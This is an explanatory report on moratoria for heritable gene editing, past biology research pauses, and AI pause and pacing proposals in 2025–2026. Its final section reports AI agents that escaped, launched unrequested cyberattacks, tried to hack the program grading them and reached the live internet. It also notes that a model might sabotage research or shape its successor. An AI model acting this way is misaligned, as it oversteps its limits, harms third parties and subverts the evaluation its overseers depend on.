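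No US law explicitly makes heritable editing illegal, but Congress blocks clinical trials of it through the Aderholt Amendment, a paragraph attached to the yearly bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product in people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may start if the agency does not object within 30 days. A rule that only stopped officials from reviewing applications might therefore have let trials start by default. The amendment instead forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never begin and no trial can lawfully start.

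The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left it out of the draft bill for fiscal 2020. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he agreed to restore it after hearing from colleagues, as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health law took up the matter. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, also accepted the amendment but complained that it denied every application regardless of merit. Seed Today's *House Approves FY27 Agriculture Spending Bill* reports that the House has since passed a fiscal 2027 spending bill that keeps the provision.

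This is the nearest thing to a fixed moratorium that any large country has. It runs for a year at a time, and Congress has renewed it for about a decade. In Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, said it had "held a line" while people discussed whether the stop should be permanent. But it began before He Jiankui's experiment, so the 2019 proposal didn't cause it. If it expired, the FDA would go back to judging applications one by one, so the change would be less dramatic than the end of a moratorium with no other rules in place.

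### China makes implantation a crime

China, where the scandal took place, changed its rules more than any other country. Scientific American reported that new penalties in 2019 included fines of up to $15,000 and a five-year research ban for scientists, and that institutions could lose their medical licences. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that several leading Chinese ethicists called for better monitoring and registration in *Nature* in May 2019.

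The more important change was an amendment to China's criminal law, which took effect in March 2021. It made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years, the same as He Jiankui received under the old law, or seven if the circumstances are especially serious. The amendment makes the law clearer, because prosecutors no longer have to present an experiment on embryos as a case of practising medicine without a licence.

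In July 2024 China's science ministry added ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable editing for now. Violating them carries no prison sentence, and they depend on ethics committees and research institutions to apply them. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) summarises a study by Wang, Shang and Zhang, who judged the post-2018 regulations effective but saw gaps, which they blamed on the speed of the technology and regulators' fear of stifling innovation.

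### South Africa's disputed guidelines

South Africa came closest to writing a conditional framework into national policy, but the attempt did not last long. In May 2024, its National Health Research Ethics Council issued guidelines with a section on research into heritable editing. The conditions were similar to those in the 2017 and 2020 reports and included a scientific and medical justification, strict ethical oversight, evidence of safety and efficacy, and long-term monitoring.

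Hardly anyone noticed the change until a conference in Pretoria that September, when an audience member told Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, that South Africa now permitted heritable editing. The next month, Baylis and Hasson (2024) warned in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the new language appeared to make the country the first to permit it explicitly.

The council denied it. Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024) reported that the council's chairperson, Penelope Engel-Hills, pointed to section 57 of the National Health Act, which carries a fine and up to five years in prison, and to a line in the guidelines telling researchers to obey all relevant laws. But section 57 is about reproductive cloning, which it defines as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction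 of a human being". Read literally, that definition also covers editing an embryo to have a child. Thaldar (2025), a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, replied that on ordinary principles of interpretation the section bans cloning but does not ban heritable editing outright. The section's heading supports his reading, although the definition supports the council's. Only a court or parliament could settle the matter.

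By mid-2025 the council had replaced the disputed section with a placeholder saying that the country needs more discussion first. The episode somewhat supports the worry that conditions create momentum, because the council had meant its list to guide ethical review, and within months academics were citing it as permission.

### The people who wanted to go ahead

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, made the first open challenge. In June 2019 he announced plans to create more gene-edited babies, also with protection against HIV. Russian law prohibited most genetic engineering, but nobody was sure how it applied to embryos. Rebrikov intended to seek approval from three government agencies, and told *Nature* he was tempted to go ahead while the government was still working out its rules. By October he had backed down and said he would not implant an edited embryo without the health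 ministry's approval. There is no sign that the ministry gave it, or that any child was born.

After that, little happened in public for about five years. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos for research at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that he saw no sign that anyone wanted to take the work to the clinic until 2025, when several companies appeared at once.

| Company | Status | Stated aim or limit | Where it would work |
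|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | Closed by March 2026 | Prevent inherited disease; have the US rider revised | United States |
| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 | Make genetic technology as ordinary as eyeglasses, including for intelligence | Considered trials on adults in Próspera, Honduras |
| Preventive | Active in May 2026 | Find out whether the newest tools can correct serious conditions safely | Reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates |
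| Origin Genomics | Active in September 2026 | Repair disease genes, with independent ethics oversight | United States only |

The two closures had no obvious link to law or ethics; a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributed them to money and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the new company was still testing its method on cells. Preventive was still pursuing its plans in May, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026). Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington had told NPR (2025) that avoiding the subject amounted to "burying our head in the sand".

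Neither of the surviving companies is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that with enough money someone could probably get edited embryos implanted abroad within 12 to 24 months. That same month Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use. By contrast, the societies behind the ten-year moratorium had just estimated that the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

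Patents may restrain the companies too. The Broad Institute licenses base editing and prime editing, another method that rewrites DNA without cutting both strands. It told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company that wanted to sell embryo editing with these tools would have to persuade the institute to allow it or find a country where its patents don't apply.

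### Have there been more births?

No birth of a gene-edited child has been confirmed since the third child from He Jiankui's experiment, but later births could have gone unreported. His project stayed out of the news until after the twins were born, although dozens of people knew about it or suspected it, and a team that did not want fame would have no reason to announce a birth. The Chinese authorities confirmed the three known births only after the experiment had become public.

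He Jiankui is free and has returned to gene editing. Foong (2025), summarising a talk by Hank Greely in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, wrote that He Jiankui has no support from the Chinese government. No further pregnancy has been reported.

### What explains the restraint?

Scientists called for no more edited babies, and so far as anyone knows, there have been none. It is hard to tell how much their calls contributed, because several other things also discouraged heritable editing and we can't observe what would have happened without the calls. The order of events helps a little to separate these influences.

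Older laws explain much of the restraint after 2018. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in 2014, describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells. Thirteen prohibited germline modification, and the fourteenth was the United States, where the FDA controlled clinical trials. So most countries with the laboratories to attempt heritable editing had a legal barrier before CRISPR babies were a practical possibility. But law can't be the whole explanation, because China had a prohibition in 2018 and it failed. Baylis and colleagues also found 28 countries with no policy on heritable editing, and left nearly 90 others unexamined. In theory, anyone determined enough could have gone to a country without a policy, but nobody seems to have done so.

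He Jiankui's punishment probably made a secret trial less attractive. A columnist whose article the Center for Genetics and Society republished in 2026 had heard from scientists who privately favoured embryo editing but were too timid to say so, and thought He Jiankui's jailing was on their minds. That is a guess at their motives, and it concerns speech more than experiments. The prison sentence also can't explain Rebrikov's retreat, because he promised to wait for approval in October 2019, two months before the Shenzhen court passed sentence. By then Rebrikov had seen He Jiankui lose his job and his reputation, and had himself received what many took to be a rebuke from WHO.

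Technical risk is a stronger explanation for the restraint. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia used CRISPR on embryos with one faulty copy of a gene that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome. Egli told Zimmer (2026) that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic", and few doctors would start a pregnancy on those odds. His 2026 experiments with base editing showed none of that large-scale damage, though some embryos were still mosaics. Companies appeared as the tools improved, even though the laws were much the same in 2025 as in 2020 and He Jiankui's conviction still stood. This is what one would expect if fear of failure had been holding people back. It isn't a clean test, because wealthy technology investors had also become interested. One of them, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, invested in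 Preventive.

Demand is tiny for the medical uses that are closest to being feasible and that most scientists consider defensible. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit, counting only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. The 2020 commission thought there might be up to 200 such couples in India for beta-thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Nearly all other at-risk couples can have their embryos tested instead. Berry concluded that the only real market was enhancement, and told the Berkeley meeting that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. That is out of reach for now. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genes, and Egli told Zimmer that he could imagine changing perhaps three to five in one embryo.

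It is hard to find a clear case of a government, company or scientist changing course because of a call for a moratorium. China acted after a scandal on its own soil, and Rebrikov deferred to his health ministry. The companies formed and kept working despite the 2019 call, and Origin Genomics launched ten months after the 2025 call. South Africa looks like the best candidate, since its council withdrew the disputed section after the societies called for a ten-year moratorium. But council members had agreed at a meeting in December 2024, five months before that call, to revise the section.

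The calls for a moratorium may still have had a less visible effect, by making heritable editing so disreputable that clinics, funders and young scientists never considered it. Condemnation of He Jiankui, which also came from supporters of the conditional framework, would have done much of that anyway. Most likely, few people tried heritable editing because the tools were poor and there were few patients, and existing law hindered those who worked openly. If so, the restraint has not yet been tested under harder conditions, when editing is reliable and many people want to pay for it.

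## What happened when scientists did pause their research?

Hardly anyone was ready to make more gene-edited babies after 2018, so a moratorium would have stopped little work. In three other cases, laboratories put off experiments they wanted to do and already knew how to do. In 1974, molecular biologists postponed some recombinant DNA experiments. In 2012, influenza researchers paused experiments to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for a wider class of virus experiments.

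### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard of this work at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

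In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The 11 signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, urged caution about linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA but did not ask scientists to defer those experiments.

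The pause was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading, with no fixed end date. But the signatories asked for an international meeting early the next year, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

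Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Some Europeans were suspicious of it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague call the pause an American "closed shop". On this view, the Americans already had interesting first results and would go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out.

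The meeting took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson had signed the letter seven months earlier, but according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* he now opposed the pause. Most participants agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

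NIH released guidelines based on these principles in June 1976. Each permitted experiment had a biological containment level and a physical one, which ranged from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers on exit). At the middle biological level, EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. *Pathogen Security* notes that the guidelines banned some experiments outright. Institutions with NIH funding also had to set up local biosafety committees.

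Legislators proposed controls, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. It could also amend them. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules in December 1978 and again in the early 1980s. By then, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg, which the looser rules soon made obsolete.

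The guidelines have been much amended but are still in force after 50 years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The comment period closed in October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

H5N1 rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 or a hybrid of it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

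On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in a letter in *Nature* and *Science*. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets, but they would keep studying how well natural strains spread. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and international organisations consider how to oversee it.

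The pause lasted far longer than the planned 60 days. A WHO meeting in February supported extending it, and the advisory board changed its mind about publication at the end of March, after the papers had been revised. Both papers had appeared in full by June, but the experiments remained on hold. The pause ended on 23 January 2013, after a year and three days, when 40 researchers declared that its aims had been met in some countries. They said nobody should resume in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States. The US health department issued its rules the following month, with seven criteria for funding such experiments.

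No one is known to have broken the pause. Keeping it was much easier because few laboratories had the skill and containment facilities for the work, and the leaders of the two most advanced teams had signed.

### A funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The gain-of-function research that worries regulators gives a germ new properties that could make it more dangerous, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains to fear and to prepare vaccines. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents with dangerous germs. Staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

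On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had government funding or used private money to stop voluntarily. NIH identified 18 projects and later let about half of them continue, either because the pause did not cover them or because they were needed to protect public health.

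The pause was to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a policy, with no fixed end date. The advisory board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause that December, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

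Whether anyone broke the pause depends on who interprets its definition, and a funder that enforces its own pause does the interpreting itself. NIH was funding bat coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a US organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016 it considered whether the pause covered them and decided that it did not. Critics have disputed that decision ever since.

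### The 2025 order and what followed

The 2017 framework did not last. A 2024 policy was due to replace it in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and giving officials 120 days to write another policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said that, unlike earlier policies, this one had enforcement mechanisms, and accused researchers of using subjective interpretation to evade oversight.

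The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a policy, as Reason (2025) reported that month. The government issued the policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct germ. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, an independent body reviews it before any federal money is awarded. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

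The policy therefore bans one class of experiments indefinitely and governs another through a standing framework. The line between the two classes is unclear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a broader objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which thinks the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

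Meanwhile, the condition for ending the suspension has changed. According to PolicyRisk's *Crackdown*, the order suspended the research at least until the new policy was complete. Once it was, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end only when agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, shows no such guidance from NIH and describes the flagged research as still paused.

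According to the Huxiu article, 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a policy meant to prevent pandemics.

### The three pauses compared

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 transmission | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Resistance gene put into *E. coli*; fears about tumour viruses | Two teams make the virus spread between ferrets | Accidents in US government laboratories |
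| Scope | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| Declared by | 11 scientists, for a National Academy committee | 39 influenza researchers | US government |
| Enforced by | Nobody | Nobody | Federal funding agencies |
| Planned length | No date; a meeting early in 1975 | 60 days | No date |
| Actual length | 7 months | 12 months | 38 months |
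| Known breaches | None | None | None admitted; the Wuhan work is disputed |
| Exit condition | Hazards evaluated or spread preventable | Time up; later, national rules in place | Review complete and policy adopted |
| Replaced by | Asilomar's interim rules, then the 1976 NIH guidelines | US funding criteria of 2013; other countries' own rules | 2017 review framework |

Only the H5N1 pause had a stated end date, and it lasted six times as long as planned. The 2025 suspension had a deadline for the policy that would end it, and that deadline was missed too. Both times the restriction continued because the rules weren't ready, and none of these pauses simply lapsed. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that a moratorium will expire before anything replaces it, but it also means that researchers can wait longer than planned to resume their work.

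The recombinant DNA pause ended soonest, and it had a scheduled meeting. One case is weak evidence, but a scheduled meeting at least forces people to decide something.

 

A framework followed each of the three pauses, but the US government would probably have written rules after the ferret experiments even without a pause. The frameworks did not always settle the debate. The wider funding pause began only 20 months after the 2013 criteria for H5N1, and the 2017 framework was replaced by a new policy, followed by a suspension and then a partial ban. The rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, became looser.

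The outcomes probably differed because experience could provide better evidence of safety for recombinant DNA research than for work on enhanced flu viruses. Thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without harm were good evidence that the typical experiment was safe. With an enhanced flu virus, the fear is that one rare accident will start a pandemic, and years without an accident are much weaker evidence against that risk. The argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory also made regulators less willing to relax restrictions.

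### Promises and money

The two voluntary pauses held without any penalties, so a promise can be enough for a year or so. Conditions were favourable because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders had made the promise themselves, and a scientist who cheated and wanted credit would have had trouble publishing the result without revealing when the experiment took place. He Jiankui wanted credit too, but that didn't restrain him, so the wish for credit can't fully explain why the pauses held.

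Every restraint that lasted longer than a year was tied to research funding. NIH's guidelines are a condition of its grants, and *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* records that other federal agencies adopted them and that they influenced private companies. But the scientists who paused voluntarily also depended on funders. NIH had funded both ferret teams, and the signatories knew it could impose a pause if they didn't agree to one. There are too few cases to tell how long scientists would have kept their promises without pressure from funders.

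A funder can also restrain only the research it pays for. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take new legislation. It can only encourage institutions without federal funding to follow the rules, and it warns that not following them may count against those institutions if they later apply for funding. Investors fund the companies that want to edit embryos, so a public funder would have little influence over those companies.

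### Is Asilomar a good model?

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that they can govern themselves, but critics complain first that it left out moral and political questions. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with biohazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate moved in these years from the ethics of altering human beings to laboratory accidents and regulation. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade, a member of the public from Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to remind Berg that scientists had been urging a public discussion of the moral and political questions.

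The Asilomar agenda also left out biological weapons. Governments had a separate treaty for these, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, went on to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree on laboratory safety in four days, but it left questions about heritable editing unsettled, and scientists had to take them up again 40 years later.

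The other main complaint is that scientists were judging their own work. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". An AI expert interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* described the general problem as putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". But some scientists interviewed for the same paper think nobody else knows enough to do the job.

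*Pathogen Security* defends the guidelines, arguing that they were easier to update than laws, that laboratories without government money also came to use them, and that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early. The last point will persuade only people who think the legislation would have been worse. The rules also require at least two members of each local biosafety committee to come from outside the institution, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

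Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested Berg's fear. In July 1976 the city council, unhappy with Harvard's plans, voted for a six-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work, despite letters from Watson and Berg to the mayor. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that a board of citizens then spent five months questioning experts on both sides. Early in 1977 the city let the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond NIH's, which did not cripple the work. *Asilomar Goes Underground* found that biotechnology firms around Boston came to welcome local rules because they made business more predictable, and that such rules multiplied even as fear of the research faded. This is good evidence that the scientists at Asilomar could have involved the public more than they did.

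### The pauses nobody hears about

These three cases are famous partly because people complied. Calls to pause that scientists ignore leave little for historians to study, so a list of well-known pauses makes pausing look easier than it is. Time's *Doomsday* compared the 1974 letter with a 1939 appeal by physicists to keep atomic data from Germany by not publishing it. That appeal failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and it seldom appears in lists of successful restraint.

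Some successful pauses are missing from the record too. Berg put off his own experiment before anyone had called for a moratorium, and historians know about it because he became the best-known figure in the debate. Other scientists may have dropped dangerous projects without telling anyone. Nobody can count either kind of missing case, so the record shows that a research pause can hold, but not how often.

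## Which AI pauses have been proposed, and which have happened?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused part of its training, for two weeks or less each time, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed a training run by at least six weeks. By then most proposals from inside the industry were for pacing, which means slowing progress without halting it.

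### From a six-month stop to pacing

The 2023 letter is the best-known AI counterpart of the five-year moratorium that Lander and colleagues proposed for heritable editing. Its signatories wanted developers to pause work above a set threshold for at least six months and use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. If developers refused, governments were to impose the pause. It was much shorter than the proposed moratorium on heritable editing, but it would have interrupted daily work at several companies.

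Two proposals from 2025 have no end date. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised that October, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. These conditions are much like those of the 2015 gene-editing summit, and again no named body decides whether they have been met.

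A month later Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement that would put such a ban into practice, with the United States and China in the lead. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and track AI chips. The trillion-weight model described earlier would need about 120 times that much computing, so the limit would end frontier training as companies now do it. The draft also restricts some research, since better methods can produce the same ability with less computing.

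The word "pacing" spread in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A request for tools is easier to sign than a request to stop, and people who disagree about when to slow down can still support it.

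Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in June, on the grounds that its internal data showed models approaching recursive self-improvement. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*, noted that the call came with caveats and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, there are three steps:

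1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

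McKay (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* that none of the steps would slow AI development much by itself. The first only makes promises checkable, and the other two need other people to agree.

The second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and is more specific. Amodei wants a law that includes risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The government could block a model's public release, or a company's internal training or use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible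 and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### How a halt, a compute cap and a waiting period work

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a halt in which the government would forbid companies to improve their frontier models for a time, including models that only their staff use. One way to enforce this is to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Customers would keep the products they have, and auditors wouldn't have to judge what a training run is for, because every training run would break the rule. Lifland and colleagues thought the US government could do this almost immediately, but saw it as a stopgap until there were rules under which training could resume.

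A compute cap lets research continue with less computing power. The most detailed version comes from the same group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, defined broadly as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would then check.

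In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a cap cuts the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. Because most of the computing power taken from capabilities research goes to serving paying customers, a company should find a cap easier to accept than a halt.

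The cap is a percentage, so it allows more research computing as companies buy more chips. Lowering research's share from 66% to 15%, the level Larsen and Dean use for their forecast, cuts research computing by more than three-quarters. But a company that doubled its total computing power every year would return to its original amount of research computing after a little over two years. By then, its researchers would also have learned to do more with that amount.

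Classifying the jobs is harder than counting them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research and that there are many edge cases. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, which might use outside computers or mislabel capabilities work. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percentage points. That is still large under a 15% cap, since a company could be at 21% and appear to comply.

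In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around the sorting problem. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that each company published nearly all the code and results from its safety research, rather than judge whether the research was really about safety. This relies on the theory that companies won't publish advances that would help their competitors.

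A waiting period keeps new models out of AI research for a set time, during which researchers work with older models. Suppose a company finishes training a new model on 1 March. Under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted, the company's researchers could use the model to improve future models from 15 March. A 90-day wait would delay this until 30 May. Lifland and colleagues' version, which allows only models at least nine months old to do AI research, would delay it until December.

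The delay gives people time to examine a model before it helps to build its successor. Lifland and colleagues gave as one reason for the rule that a model might sabotage the research or shape the next model to suit itself. The wait matters more as progress speeds up, because two weeks is a small part of the cycle for a company that produces a new model every six months but half the cycle if it produces one every four weeks.

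Anthropic's wording covers its own capabilities research, so the company could still sell the model during the wait, and a customer could use it for AI research straight away. For this reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026), distinguishes waits that apply only inside a company from waits that also cover its customers. It also describes a freeze, under which no model above a set capability level may do AI research at all. Lifland and Dean slightly prefer a cap on AI R&D compute to a wait, with little confidence, and would ideally combine them, because a cap takes effect immediately and a wait has more effect later.

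Leicht calls caps "input limits" and counts waits as "speed limits". The third approach, which Leicht calls "safety gates", makes further development depend on passing a safety standard, as conditional frameworks do for heritable editing. Amodei favours gates over caps, and Leicht would use all three approaches in sequence.

### What has actually stopped

| What stopped | When in 2026 | Trigger | Length or end |
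|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From 12 June | US government order | 18 days; order lifted on 30 June |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Announced 18 August | Followed an escape by AI agents in July | Two weeks |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | From 20 September | An agent reached the live internet | Ended 1 October |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | From November | None; a precaution | At least six weeks |
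| Use of new Anthropic models to improve later ones | Announced 30 November | None; an experiment | 14 days for each frontier model |

The June order restricted access to two models but did not restrict training. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received a letter on 12 June telling it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It complied by switching the models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

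Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed. The episode is good evidence that a government can take a frontier model off the market within hours, but little evidence on whether it could stop training, which happens out of public view.

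OpenAI's two pauses did stop training. The first, which Axios reported in August, covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The month before, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents had also tried to hack the program grading them.

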